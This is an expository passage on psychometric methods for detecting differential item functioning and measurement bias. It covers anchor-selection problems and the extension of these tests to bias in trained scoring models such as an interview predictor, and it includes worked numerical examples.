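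The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss an item that favors one group at low scores and the other at high scores, because it adds up signed differences. Suppose each group has 100 people at each of three score levels. From the lowest level to the highest, 20, 50 and 80 people answer correctly in the reference group, against 35, 50 and 65 in the focal group. The reference group has 7.5 fewer right answers than expected at the low level and 7.5 more at the high level. These differences sum to zero, so the common odds ratio is exactly 1 and delta is 0. Yet at the high level the reference group's odds of answering correctly are more than twice the focal group's.

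The test can sometimes detect non-uniform DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, point out that curves with different slopes need not cross within the relevant range of the trait. If nearly everybody is on one side of the crossing point, the differences mostly have the same sign, so the test can detect them. It still gives only one average odds ratio, even though the effect varies.

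### Logistic regression

A more general method predicts the answer from the matching score and the group. With S for the score and G equal to 0 in the reference group and 1 in the focal group, the model is

log odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

The coefficient β₂ moves the focal group's line up or down, and β₃ changes its slope. The analyst fits three versions of the model. The first contains only the score, the second adds the group term, and the third adds the group-by-score term. If the second fits significantly better than the first, that is evidence of uniform DIF. If the third fits better than the second, the DIF is non-uniform. Each of these comparisons is a likelihood-ratio test with one degree of freedom. Comparing the first version with the third tests for both kinds of DIF at once, with two degrees of freedom.

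In the word problem, the odds of a right answer rise sixfold from the low level to the high level in both groups, from 0.67 to 4 in the reference group and from 0.43 to 2.57 in the focal group. The lines have the same slope, so β₃ is close to zero. The focal group's log odds are lower by 0.44, 0.41 and 0.44 at the three levels, so β₂ is about −0.43. Multiplying by 2.35 gives −1.01, the same delta as before.

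For the item with crossing curves, β₃ captures the effect that the Mantel-Haenszel test missed. The analyst then has to interpret β₂ carefully, because it is the gap between the groups at S = 0 and so depends on where zero falls on the scale.

Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers introduced the logistic regression method in 1990. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) presents it as a generalisation of the model behind the Mantel-Haenszel test, which was not designed for effects that vary with the trait. The regression assumes that the log odds of a correct answer change linearly with the trait, and guessing can break this assumption. Someone who guesses at random on a question with four options has a 25% chance of being right, so the true probability of a correct answer levels off at 25% instead of falling to zero. Extended models add a lower limit for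 guessing and an upper limit for lapses of attention.

### Comparing item parameters

Logistic regression uses the matching score as a stand-in for the trait. An IRT analysis instead estimates the trait, θ, and the item parameters together from all the answers. It then tests whether the item's discrimination, a, and difficulty, b, are the same in both groups.

The two groups must first be on the same scale. If an analyst fitted the model to each group separately and set the average θ to zero in each, every item would appear harder for a less able group. Analysts usually fix the mean and variance of θ in the reference group, estimate them in the focal group, and constrain some items, called anchor items, to have equal parameters in both. The result for the studied item is then relative to those anchors.

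For a likelihood-ratio test, the analyst compares nested models as in factor analysis, first letting a and b differ on the studied item and then holding both equal, which gives two degrees of freedom. Lord's chi-square test estimates the parameters in each group, links the scales and compares the difference with its standard error. If only difficulty can differ, the statistic is

χ² = (b_F − b_R)² / (SE_F² + SE_R²)

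where F and R stand for focal and reference. A difference of 0.43 with a standard error of 0.12 in each group gives 6.4, which is significant.

In *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*, Meyer, Griston and colleagues (2026) applied Lord's test to 777 usable responses to a 20-question survey. They found no significant or sizeable DIF between men and other students. Three questions differed by 1 to 1.5 on the delta scale between students from underrepresented minorities and the rest, but none of these differences was significant after a correction for multiple testing. The correction is needed because testing 20 fair items at a 5% threshold produces one false alarm on average. Two of the three questions were easier for the minority students. Meyer and colleagues concluded that the items needed monitoring but showed no substantive threat to fairness. Under the NCES rule all three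 would be in class A, although the same differences in a larger sample could put them in class B. The reported test allowed only difficulty to differ between groups, so it could not detect non-uniform DIF.

Their survey follows the Rasch model, a special case in which every item has the same discrimination. This model also explains why matching on the total score can work. Among people with the same total, the chance of having answered a given item correctly does not depend on θ, so the groups' trait distributions do not affect the comparison. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, starts from Holland and Thayer's proof that under this model identical item curves satisfy the Mantel-Haenszel null hypothesis. The total has to include the studied item. If the analyst matches on the rest score, the chance of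 a right answer still depends on θ, and groups with different trait distributions can differ on a fair item. When items have unequal discriminations, the exact result no longer holds for the total score either.

### SIBTEST and residual-based tests

SIBTEST (simultaneous item bias test) measures DIF in proportions instead of odds. The analyst matches people on their scores on the other items, finds the difference between the groups' proportions of right answers at each score level, and averages these differences, weighting each by the number of people at that level. If the three levels in the word problem came from the other items, the average would be (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.08)/3, or about 0.093. The full procedure first uses regression to adjust the proportions for differences in the groups' trait distributions. SIBTEST can also test a bundle of items together, such as all the questions about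 one reading passage.

A version called crossing SIBTEST estimates the point where the curves cross and reverses the sign of the differences on one side of it. In the example where the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio was exactly 1, the differences of −0.15 and 0.15 then add up instead of cancelling. *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* reports a simulation of 384 conditions in which the SIBTEST approach and logistic regression were equally powerful at detecting non-uniform DIF.

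Residual-based tests need only one IRT model for everyone. The analyst uses it to calculate each person's probability of a right answer, then subtracts that from the actual answer, scored 1 or 0. If the average residual is lower in the focal group, its members do worse than their estimated trait level predicts, which points to uniform DIF. Squared residuals are the main evidence of non-uniform DIF. On the item with crossing curves, able members of the focal group fail more often than the model predicts, and weak ones succeed more often. Their raw residuals can average zero, but their squared residuals are larger than the reference group's. Wallin and Huang note that the single model initially treats every item as invariant, so many biased items would distort its predictions.

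### Significance and size

DIF tests depend on sample size just as the χ² test of invariance does, so with enough people a difference too small to matter will be statistically significant. In *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) compared 11-year-olds with 15-year-olds on eight health complaints, using reports from 180,553 adolescents. Six of the eight items showed significant uniform DIF, including backache, which had a delta of only 0.66 in absolute value. The researchers singled out stomach ache, at 1.45, and difficulty sleeping, at 1.66. Among adolescents with an average total score, nearly 83% of the 15-year-olds reported trouble sleeping, compared with 70% of the 11-year-olds.

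In small samples, judging items by effect size alone can make fair items appear to have DIF. In simulations by Cichrová and colleagues with 200 people or fewer, most of the fair items that a test wrongly flagged had an apparently large effect. This is expected, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small sample. With 10,000 people and strong DIF elsewhere in the test, up to 44% of the fair items were significant, but their effects were negligible. Requiring both significance and a minimum effect size, as the NCES rule does, removes most of these large-sample false alarms.

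Whether an item is flagged can depend on the criterion used. *Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function* describes 272 analyses of the same 35 questions about physical ability, which flagged anywhere from none to all 35. Every analysis that flagged more than ten used a likelihood-ratio criterion, and corrections for multiple testing did not prevent this. *Ordinal measurement invariance of three retained GAEU-1 dimensions* compares Chilean and Ecuadorian students on 15 questionnaire items. Eight items had significant DIF, but none reached the planned minimum effect, an increase of 0.02 in a pseudo-R². This increase measures how much better the model predicts answers when it includes the group. A minimum of 0.01 would have flagged one item.

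Limits on effect size are conventions too, and they don't translate well from one measure to another. The usual SIBTEST limits of 0.059 and 0.088 came from a small simulation that matched them to the delta limits of 1 and 1.5. The word problem, at 0.093, has large DIF by these limits, but its delta is at the bottom of class B, the moderate range. Cichrová and colleagues repeated the matching with 1,008 simulated settings and 1,000 data sets in each. They recommend limits of 0.085 and 0.122, which would make the word problem moderate on both measures.

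In logistic regression, analysts often call an increase in pseudo-R² negligible below 0.035 and large from 0.07. In the researchers' simulations with uniform DIF, these limits put only 27% of the biased items in the right class. New limits of 0.010 and 0.021 raised this to 63%, while delta classified 59% correctly. The researchers defined the right class by the area between the groups' curves, using limits derived from delta, so these percentages measure agreement with a convention more than with an independent standard of harm. For non-uniform DIF, the new limits classified only 42% correctly, partly because logistic regression did not find significant DIF in nearly half of the biased items.

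Even with the new limits, the measures can disagree on real data. The sleep item's DIF is large by delta, moderate by pseudo-R² and negligible by one average difference in proportions. Reporting only the class hides this disagreement, so it is safer to also give the estimate, its standard error and the two curves.

### From single items to the whole test

A decision usually depends on a total score, and the effects of several items on that total can cancel or add up. At a given trait level, the difference in expected total score between the groups is the sum of the differences on the items:

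D(θ) = Σ [P_F(right answer to item j | θ) − P_R(right answer to item j | θ)]

Psychometricians call a difference in expected total score between matched members of two groups differential test functioning. Suppose matched members of the focal group are ten percentage points less likely to answer each of four questions correctly. Their expected total is 0.4 points lower. If four other questions favour them by the same amount, the difference in the total is zero.

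Small effects in one direction are easier to overlook. An item with a delta of −0.5 is in class A whatever the sample size, so it would not be flagged. If half of the reference group answers it correctly, about 44.7% of the focal group does. Ten such items together lower the focal group's expected total by about half a point, the difference that Khademi and colleagues thought worth detecting on a 40-question test.

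Items whose DIF cancels out can still cause bias. Their effects may balance at an average trait level but not at the level of the pass mark, especially if some of the DIF is non-uniform. If all the algebra questions favour one group and all the geometry questions favour the other, the effects may balance over the whole test, but separate algebra and geometry scores would both be biased. Dropping only the items that favour the focal group would then bias the total score against that group, even though fewer items with DIF remain.

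## How can bias be told from a true group difference when no item is known to be fair?

The DIF methods described so far rely on a matching score or anchor items that are free of bias, but analysts often have no independent grounds for trusting either. If the score or anchors are biased, the analyst matches people who aren't comparable, and the results can falsely show bias in fair items or a difference between groups.

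### The shift that leaves the data unchanged

Suppose that all DIF is uniform. For a member of the focal group, the log odds of a right answer to item j are

a_j θ + d_j + γ_j

Here a_j is the item's discrimination and d_j is its intercept in the reference group. The DIF effect γ_j is how much easier the item is for a focal group member than for a reference group member with the same θ. A fair item has γ_j = 0. The focal group's mean trait level is μ, and the reference group's mean is fixed at 0.

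Now add a constant c to the trait level of everyone in the focal group, so that its mean becomes μ + c, and lower each DIF effect by a_j c. The log odds become

a_j (θ + c) + d_j + (γ_j − a_j c) = a_j θ + d_j + γ_j

The constant cancels, so everyone has the same chance of answering each item correctly as before. Both sets of numbers predict exactly the same data, and a larger sample can't tell them apart. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that, for tests of three or more items, this shift is the only ambiguity left in the model when both samples are very large. Knowing the true γ of a single item would remove it, so one genuine anchor is enough in principle.

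The factor model has the same problem. In the earlier example, the focal group's average answer was 0.5 higher on the statement about talking to strangers and equal on the other three statements. The groups may be equally extraverted, with the first statement's intercept 0.5 higher for the focal group. Or the focal group may be 0.625 standard deviations more extraverted, with its intercepts for the other three statements 0.5 lower. With loadings of 0.8, both explanations give the same averages.

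If item discriminations (slopes) may also differ between groups, the data can't determine the spread of the trait either. Items with slopes 20% flatter in the focal group produce the same data as items with equal slopes and a focal group whose trait levels are all 20% closer to zero. The analyst then has to fix both the location and the scale of the trait, as Wallin and Huang (2026) show in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*.

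### Five items, several explanations

In their review of DIF methods, Wallin and Huang give an example with five items that all have a discrimination of 1. The first three are fair, and the last two are easier for the focal group, with effects of 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose the groups have the same mean trait level. The table shows what an analyst would conclude under four ways of setting the scale.

| Assumption | Focal mean | Effects on items 1 to 5 | Sum of absolute effects |
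|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, 2 or 3 is fair | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 1.40 |
| Item 4 is fair | 0.6 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, 0, 0.2 | 2.00 |
| Item 5 is fair | 0.8 | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0 | 2.60 |
| The effects average zero | 0.28 | −0.28, −0.28, −0.28, 0.32, 0.52 | 1.68 |

All four rows fit the data equally well. An analyst who wrongly takes the fifth item as the anchor will conclude that the three fair items are harder for the focal group. An effect of 0.8 in log odds is 1.88 on the ETS delta scale, so in a large sample all three would fall in class C. The focal group would also appear to be 0.8 ahead on the trait.

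The differences between items are the same in every row; for example, the fifth item's effect is always 0.8 above the first item's and 0.2 above the fourth's. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, argue that DIF in difficulty has meaning only in these relative terms. They imagine a three-item arithmetic test taken by primary and secondary school pupils. The second and third items keep their relative difficulty in both groups, while the difficulty of the first, a subtraction, changes relative to them. One analyst anchors the scale on the second and third items because they are the majority. Another anchors it on the subtraction because content experts say it is the only item that pupils in both kinds of school should find easy. The two models fit equally well, but about half of the secondary pupils pass under the first analyst's model and about 10% under the second's.

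### Purification and partial invariance

Purification is a common way of choosing anchors from the data. The analyst starts by treating every item as fair, tests each one, removes the flagged items from the matching score, and repeats the tests until two consecutive rounds flag the same items. According to a course text by Derek Briggs and Claude Code, the software package lordif gives the flagged items separate parameters in each group after each round, uses the unflagged items to link the two scales, and estimates everyone's trait level again.

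Purification works on the five items above. Matching on all five gives roughly the effects in the last row of the table, because the total score absorbs the average bias. If the analyst flags every effect larger than 0.3 in either direction, items 4 and 5 drop out in the first round. The other three then form the anchor, and their effects return to zero.

But the first round uses the biased items too, and when there are several, they can hide one another's DIF or make fair items look biased. Chen and colleagues add that the result can depend on the order of the steps, and that p-values calculated with the final anchors don't account for uncertainty in the choice of anchors. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable set of anchors is not necessarily fair. A longer list of anchors links the groups' scales more precisely but is more likely to include a biased item.

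The choice of method also affects which items appear unbiased. In *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, Borsboom (2006) compared five analyses of the same data from English- and Spanish-speaking patients who took the Mini-Mental State Examination, a test of cognitive impairment. All five found the same five of the 21 items unbiased and the same four biased, but they disagreed about the other 12. One team had mainly used the five unbiased items as anchors. The agreement makes those anchors more credible, although all the teams analyzed the same responses.

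In factor analysis, the corresponding approach is partial invariance. In the extraversion example, letting the intercept of the strangers item differ between groups gives the correct latent mean of 0. Letting the other three intercepts differ instead gives 0.625 and fits no better. Borsboom notes that researchers can compare latent means under partial invariance, but the accuracy of the comparison depends on whether the parameters they hold equal are in fact equal across groups.

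### Priors, alignment and penalties

Other methods don't require any particular item to be fair. They allow every item to differ between groups, then set the scale so that the differences look small or simple. The scale's zero point depends on how a method defines "small."

Approximate Bayesian invariance gives each DIF effect a prior, typically a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a small variance. This assumes that most effects are small and scatter around zero. A normal prior penalises the squares of the effects, and the sum of squares is smallest when the effects average zero. With equal discriminations, a large sample and no strong prior on the group mean, the estimates for the five items would therefore be close to the last row of the table. The focal group would seem 0.28 ahead, because the assumption that biases balance out is false here.

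Alignment, which researchers use mostly to compare many groups, sets the groups' means and variances to minimise a total loss over the differences in item parameters. The loss rises quickly for small differences and levels off for large ones, so the method favours a few large differences over many moderate ones. In the example, it would select the first row. According to Pokropek and Pokropek, the software then finds the largest set of groups that share the same value for each parameter and marks the rest as non-invariant. A team could also align questionnaire scores before training a model on them.

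Lasso methods add a penalty to the usual fitting criterion and minimise

−log L + λ Σ |γ_j|

where L is the likelihood and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Many estimated effects then become exactly zero, and the items concerned serve as anchors. This assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few items have DIF. The penalty also shrinks the effects it keeps, and analysts have no agreed way of choosing λ.

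Chen and colleagues use the same sum of absolute effects without a penalty. They fit the model with an arbitrary item as the anchor, then apply the minimum-L1 rule, which shifts the scale to the point where Σ |γ_j| is smallest. The best shift is the median of the effects (0 in the example) when all discriminations are equal, and otherwise the median of γ_j/a_j weighted by the discriminations. In simulations with large DIF effects, the rule and the lasso classified items about equally well. The rule's main advantage is that it gives valid p-values and confidence intervals if its assumption about the pattern of DIF is true.

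*Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2022) treats items with DIF as outliers. Each item gives an estimate of the gap between the groups, and an item with DIF gives an estimate far from the rest. For the five items, the estimates are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, and a robust average gives little weight to the last two. The method needs no preset anchors, but it assumes that the main cluster of items is fair.

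### When most items are biased in the same direction

Change one number in the example, so that the third item is biased by 0.6 as well. The true effects are now 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and the median is 0.6. The minimum-L1 rule shifts the scale by that amount and reports

−0.6, −0.6, 0, 0, 0.2

with a focal mean of 0.6 instead of 0. The sum of absolute effects falls from 2.0 to 1.4, so by its own criterion the rule has found a better answer. But the two fair items now look biased against the focal group. Removing them would leave a test on which every item favours that group.

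Purification does no better here. When the effects are centered to average zero, items 1 to 5 have effects of −0.4, −0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. With the limit of 0.3, the analyst flags items 1, 2 and 5. Measured against items 3 and 4, item 5 differs by only 0.2, so it returns to the anchor set. The final anchors are therefore items 3, 4 and 5, the three biased items.

Chen and colleagues prove that with equal discriminations, the minimum-L1 rule is correct whenever more than half of the items are fair. If the largest discrimination is twice the smallest, more than two-thirds is enough. The rule can also succeed with fewer fair items if the biases in the two directions roughly balance. For example, if the effects were −0.8, −0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, only one item would be fair, but the median would still be zero.

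Real questionnaires don't always meet these conditions. *An examination of gender imbalance in Scottish adolescents’ vocational interests* reports DIF in 82 of 152 items on an inventory with six scales. Of the 82, 79 favoured young men, and items favouring men made up more than half of each of four scales. If those effects are real and similar in size, the median rule would treat the items favouring men on those scales as fair and many of the others as favouring women. The researchers found no average effect above their cut-off of 0.2 and concluded that they had no evidence that item bias explained the gender differences. That conclusion assumes that the analysis set its zero point correctly, and small effects in one direction can add up over a whole scale.

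*Measurement bias in caregiver‐report of early childhood behavior problems across demographic factors* describes an alignment analysis of a widely used checklist in which every item had significant DIF across caregiver characteristics. The researchers stopped looking for a representative set of items without DIF and instead looked for the items with the most DIF to remove. The significance tests don't show that all of these differences were large. The ranking of items from most to least biased depends on where alignment set the zero point for DIF.

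Sometimes a scale's items split almost evenly between those that show a group difference and those that don't. *Different Kinds of DIF* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) analysed a 16-item impulsivity scale completed by 157 male and 279 female students. On seven items, men and women gave the impulsive answer about equally often, 52% of the time on average. On the other nine, men averaged 42% and women 58%. If the nine items are fair, women in this sample were more impulsive and the seven items understate the difference. If the seven are fair, the sexes were about equally impulsive and the nine items exaggerate women's impulsivity.

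Borsboom and colleagues matched people on the nine items, and most of the other seven then showed DIF. Their explanation is that people may answer some items by comparing themselves with others of their own sex. Their example is an imaginary questionnaire about height. A woman of 5.8 feet may agree that she would do well on a basketball team because she pictures a women's team, while a man of the same height disagrees. The statement is biased as a measure of absolute height, but answers to it can still be used to rank people by height within each sex. If most of the questionnaire consisted of such statements, a fair question about reaching high shelves would look biased.

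### Is the method circular?

A more general objection is that an analyst judges each item by comparing it with the others, but the only evidence that the others are fair comes from the same kind of comparison. Under the shift formula, if γ_j = a_j c for every item, the whole bias can pass into the group mean, and every method described here will detect no DIF.

Suppose members of the focal group are modest and rate each of the four extraversion statements half a point lower than equally extraverted people in the reference group. With loadings of 0.8, a model with equal intercepts fits perfectly and estimates that the focal group is 0.625 standard deviations less extraverted. The scale passes the test of scalar invariance even though every item is biased. Janice Scheuneman explained in a 1981 passage, quoted by Bechger and colleagues, that the average bias across items becomes part of the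 apparent group difference, and only the variation between items can be detected.

Agreement between several internal methods doesn't remove the problem. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses DIF methods to study the guardrails of language models. The researchers chose their anchors with Lord's test, then checked them with logistic regression and the Mantel-Haenszel test. The anchors had less DIF by logistic regression, with a median χ² of 20.0 against 51.8 for the other candidates. This is evidence that the anchors behave more like one another across languages, but it can't rule out a bias that all of them share, because the checks use the same responses as Lord's test.

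How serious this is depends on the likely cause of the bias. A mistranslated word or an unfamiliar game usually affects one or two items, which stand out from the rest. A habit of avoiding extreme answers, a noisy test room or a whole questionnaire in a second language can affect every item. DIF analysis is good at finding isolated problems, but it detects a general one only to the extent that it affects items unevenly. If it finds nothing, a bias common to all the items is still possible.

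Researchers usually reply that the missing assumption has to come from evidence outside the responses. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for Measurement Bias*, defend sparsity this way for PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' school skills. They argue that most DIF effects should be zero because experts design and review the questions to be fair across countries. Their model doesn't need any question to be fair in every country, since each question can have its own set of countries in which it works the same way. When they applied it to 277,138 students in 37 countries, countries with similar languages or cultures tended to have similar patterns of DIF. This makes it more plausible that the estimated effects are real, but a translation that made every question harder in one country would still look like lower skill.

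An item's content can also explain why groups respond to it differently. One item on the Mini-Mental State Examination asks patients to repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts", and Spanish speakers found it easier because, as Borsboom points out, the Spanish version is easier to say. That is a reason to exclude the item from the anchors regardless of the results on the other items. Content doesn't always provide such a reason. Borsboom and colleagues found nothing in the wording of the impulsivity items to explain why they split as they did. They suggested an experiment in which some people are told to compare themselves with a fixed group, some are told to compare themselves with their own group, and some get no instruction.

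Experiments can distinguish bias from a true difference when researchers control the feature that might cause the bias. If they randomly assign bilingual people to two language versions of a questionnaire, the groups have the same expected trait level, so a systematic gap in scores must come from the versions. Researchers can't randomly assign sex or first language, so for those comparisons they might use another measure, such as observers' counts of how often people start conversations. But that measure could be biased too, as college grades could in Cleary's studies. Outside evidence matters even more for a predictor with a single output, because it has no items to serve as anchors.

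When several assumptions are defensible, Wallin and Huang recommend reporting how the group difference and the list of flagged items change from one assumption to another, instead of choosing the best-fitting model. In the arithmetic example, that would mean publishing both pass rates, 50% and 10%, and the reasons for choosing each anchor.

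## How can a trained model be put to these tests?

Invariance and DIF tests need several items, but a trained model such as the interview predictor usually gives one number per person. To test it for bias, an analyst has to decide what to use as the items and as a proxy for the latent trait.

As mentioned earlier, Tay and colleagues use the label in place of the trait. In their 2022 framework, a model shows machine-learning measurement bias if people with the same label get different predicted scores depending on their group, or if the predictions are less accurate for one group. If Y is the label and Ŷ (Y-hat) is the predicted score, people with equal labels get equal predictions on average when

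E(Ŷ | Y, G) = E(Ŷ | Y)

at every level of the label. This is the equation for scalar invariance with an observed score where the trait used to be.

The substitution makes the test practical, because the company has a questionnaire score for each volunteer. It also makes a pass weaker evidence that the model is unbiased. If the questionnaire scores second-language speakers four points too low and the model reproduces those scores perfectly, the model still passes. Tay and colleagues therefore advise researchers to run ordinary invariance tests on the questionnaire before they examine the model.

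### Comparing predictions with labels

Suppose the interview model's average prediction is 20 + 0.6Y for first-language speakers (the reference group) and 17 + 0.6Y for second-language speakers (the focal group), where Y is the questionnaire score. Second-language speakers then score three points lower, on average, than first-language speakers with the same questionnaire score. Tay and colleagues describe four ways to look for such a difference.

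The most direct test is to compare predictions for people from both groups who have the same label. At a label of 50, the average predictions are 50 and 47. The analyst has to repeat this at several labels, because the groups' lines may cross, and the averages would then match at one label but differ at others. Few samples contain enough people at each exact label, so analysts usually sort people into bands, but the groups' average labels can differ within a band. If the reference group's average label in the band from 50 to 60 is 56 and the focal group's is 54, an unbiased model with a slope of 0.6 still produces a gap of 1.2 points between their average predictions.

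Another approach is to compare whole distributions. The analyst picks subsamples whose labels have the same mean and variance in both groups, then checks whether the predictions also have the same mean and variance. The result shows how far the bias shifts a group's average. But matched subsamples are hard to recruit and may not resemble the people whom the company will actually score. Equal averages also don't show that the model is unbiased, since compensatory bias cancels out in the mean.

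Without matching, the analyst can compare the gap between the groups in the predictions with the gap in the labels. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) does this for school test answers. With about 30,000 or 1,000 answers from English learners, the gap between learners and other pupils did not differ significantly between human and machine scores. With about 200, the gap did differ significantly for two models whose training data contained an artificially high share of learners. Adding learners tended to shrink the gap, but the comparison can't show whether a smaller gap is more accurate, since the human scores might have been right.

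The unmatched comparison can also flag a model that ignores group membership. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, showed this with 26,710 spoken answers from an English test, which human raters had scored from 1 to 4. The 4,452 test-takers had six native languages, in equal numbers. The researchers built an artificial predictor from only the human score and random noise, so it treated all languages alike. Its predictions correlated at 0.83 with the human scores. Yet relative to those scores, it placed German speakers 0.13 standard deviations too low and Japanese speakers 0.11 too high, both beyond the usual warning limit of 0.1.

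The differences arise because imperfect predictions shrink towards the overall mean. German speakers had the highest average human score, 3.35, and shrinkage lowered their average prediction to 3.16. Japanese speakers had the lowest average human score, and shrinkage raised their average prediction. When Loukina and colleagues drew a subsample with the same distribution of human scores in every language group, all the differences fell below 0.02.

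One can also compare the groups' accuracy, using correlations or squared errors. This needs no matching either, but the result depends on how spread out the labels are. Suppose predictions follow 20 + 0.6Y in both groups, with a standard deviation of 6 around that line. If the labels have a standard deviation of 10 in one group and 5 in the other, the correlations are 0.71 and 0.45, even though the model treats people with equal labels identically. Conversely, a constant three-point penalty on one group's predictions doesn't change that group's correlation. A difference in accuracy therefore can't be called bias without checking the label variances, and equal correlations are weak evidence that there is no bias.

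Finally, the analyst can fit a regression with group terms:

Ŷ = β₀ + β₁Y + β₂G + β₃(Y × G) + error

This is the model from logistic-regression DIF analysis, adapted to a continuous score. In the example, β₂ is −3 and β₃ is 0, so the bias is uniform. The regression uses everyone's data without dividing people into bands, but unequal group sizes, a narrow range of labels in one group and different group means can distort its significance tests. A straight line may also fit badly at the ends of the scale. Reversing the regression to predict the labels from the scores, with the same group terms, would test for predictive bias in Cleary's sense and can give a different answer.

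David Williamson and colleagues proposed a checklist for automated essay scoring in 2012. As *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) summarises it, evaluators compare human and machine averages in each subgroup, the association between the two scores, the reliability of the machine scores, and how well the machine scores predict a second rating or an outside criterion. The checklist adds reliability to the comparisons above, but it does not match people on the human score.

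### Where bias can enter a model

A difference between groups at equal labels doesn't show what caused it. Tay and colleagues trace causes by extending the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which in 1956 described how people use visible cues to judge a trait they can't see. A trained model also uses cues, but it obtains them through several stages, each of which can introduce bias.

| Stage | Example of bias in the interview model | A possible check |
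|---|---|---|
| Label | The questionnaire understates the focal group's extraversion | Invariance and DIF tests on the questionnaire |
| Construct in its setting | Outgoing people become more reserved when interviewed in a second language | Ratings of extraversion in the interview, compared at equal labels |
| Behaviour | People who come across as equally outgoing give shorter answers in a second language | Human coding of the behaviour |
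| Features | Speech recognition drops more words from accented speech | Comparison of features with human coding |
| Training | The algorithm uses different features or weights for each group | Inspection of the model, or retraining without some features |

For a model that is a weighted sum, the contribution of each feature is easy to calculate. At a given label,

gap in predicted score = Σ βₖ × (gap in the average of feature k)

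Suppose answers from the focal group are 80 words shorter than those of reference-group members with the same label, and each word adds 0.05 points. This lowers the focal group's scores by 4 points. If its members also mention friends more often, which raises their scores by 1 point, the net gap is 3 points, as in the earlier example. The formula gives the same result whether the speakers said less or faulty transcription dropped words, so the analyst needs human coding to separate the two causes.

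Some pipelines contain several trained models in a row. In an example from Tay and colleagues, a speech recogniser produces transcripts, a second program scores their emotional tone, and a personality model uses those scores as a feature. Errors that the recogniser makes with a dialect can accumulate, but they don't always reach the final score. Kwako (2023) analysed automatic transcripts from an English speaking test and found group biases in the transcription but no resulting bias in the speaking scores.

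The order of the checks matters because each one relies on the stages before it. If second-language speakers smile less than other people with the same questionnaire scores, this counts as a difference in expression only if the questionnaire is fair and the interview doesn't change how outgoing they are. A team can rarely establish both with real data, so the lens model is more useful for listing possible sources of bias than for identifying which one is responsible.

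Bias can also arise during training even when the data are good. If the men in a training sample are more conscientious than the women, the algorithm may learn to treat signs of being male as signs of conscientiousness. Tay and colleagues also count it as bias when a team deliberately trains a separate model for each group, since the groups are then scored by different rules. They concede that this is debatable, because people in different groups may express the same trait in different words, and separate weights might then measure it better.

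The speaking-test data show that removing one difference between groups can increase another. Loukina and colleagues trained one scoring model on everyone and then six models, one for each native language. Overall accuracy hardly changed (correlations of 0.71 and 0.72). The separate models removed the differences between languages in average error. But among people with the same human score, the share of the variance in error that native language explained rose from 6.2% to 13.5%. Each model had centred its predictions on its own group's mean, so a speaker's score depended more on their group.

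### Why a single output has no anchors

A DIF analyst can compare one questionnaire item with the others. The interview model has no other items. In the notation of factor analysis, let λ be the loading of the predicted score on the trait, κ the true difference between the groups' means, and γ the bias. Then

gap in average predicted score = λκ + γ

If the focal group averages 3 points lower and λ is 6, the groups may be equally extraverted with a bias of −3, or the focal group may be half a standard deviation less extraverted with no bias. A questionnaire gives one such equation per item, so a single item known to be fair fixes the group difference in extraversion, and the bias of every other item can then be calculated. The model has only one output and therefore gives only one equation. To use that output as an anchor, the analyst would have to set γ to zero, which assumes that the model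 is unbiased before testing it.

The second unknown therefore has to be pinned down with something else. Four designs do this in different ways.

| What serves as the item | What stands in for the trait | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted score | The label | Predicted scores and labels |
| Several outputs of the model | A factor behind the outputs | Three or more outputs per person, but no labels |
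| The predicted score | A factor behind the questionnaire items | Predicted scores and answers to every item |
| Each input feature | The label | Feature values and labels |

All four also require each person's group membership, and they should be run on people who were not in the model's training data, because predictions for training data follow the labels too closely. Testing organisations have begun to recommend such analyses. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) advises DIF tests on human scores and then on machine scores, factor analysis of the machine scores, and DIF-style tests of the features. It also lists differential algorithmic functioning (DAF), a method for testing a model's decisions.

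### The predicted score matched on the label

This design treats the predicted score as the studied item and the label as the matching variable, as in the regression above. It takes the least work of the four because every team that has validated a model already has both the scores and the labels. It can detect uniform and non-uniform differences and measure their size in points, but it can't detect bias that the model has learned from the label.

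Loukina and colleagues applied it to their scoring model for all languages. Among people with the same human score, the model scored Japanese speakers 0.33 points lower than Spanish speakers on the four-point scale and German speakers 0.16 points higher. Without matching, German speakers had appeared to lose 0.11 points relative to Spanish speakers, so the two methods gave opposite directions for the German–Spanish difference.

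The matched result may not be right. The differences almost exactly follow the order of the groups' average human scores, which were highest for German speakers and lowest for Japanese speakers. Sočan's formula for people with equal scores implies that random error in the human scores could produce this pattern by itself. Scores from two human raters of the same answer correlated at only 0.66. Loukina and colleagues chose to treat the human scores as a gold standard, so their analysis doesn't separate this effect from bias in the model.

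### Several outputs in a factor model

Some models give more than one score per person. The interview model might score the answers to six questions separately, or six facets of extraversion such as assertiveness and warmth. An analyst can treat these scores as indicators in a multi-group factor model and test the four levels of invariance in the usual order. This requires no labels, so the company could run the test on its actual applicants and repeat it every year.

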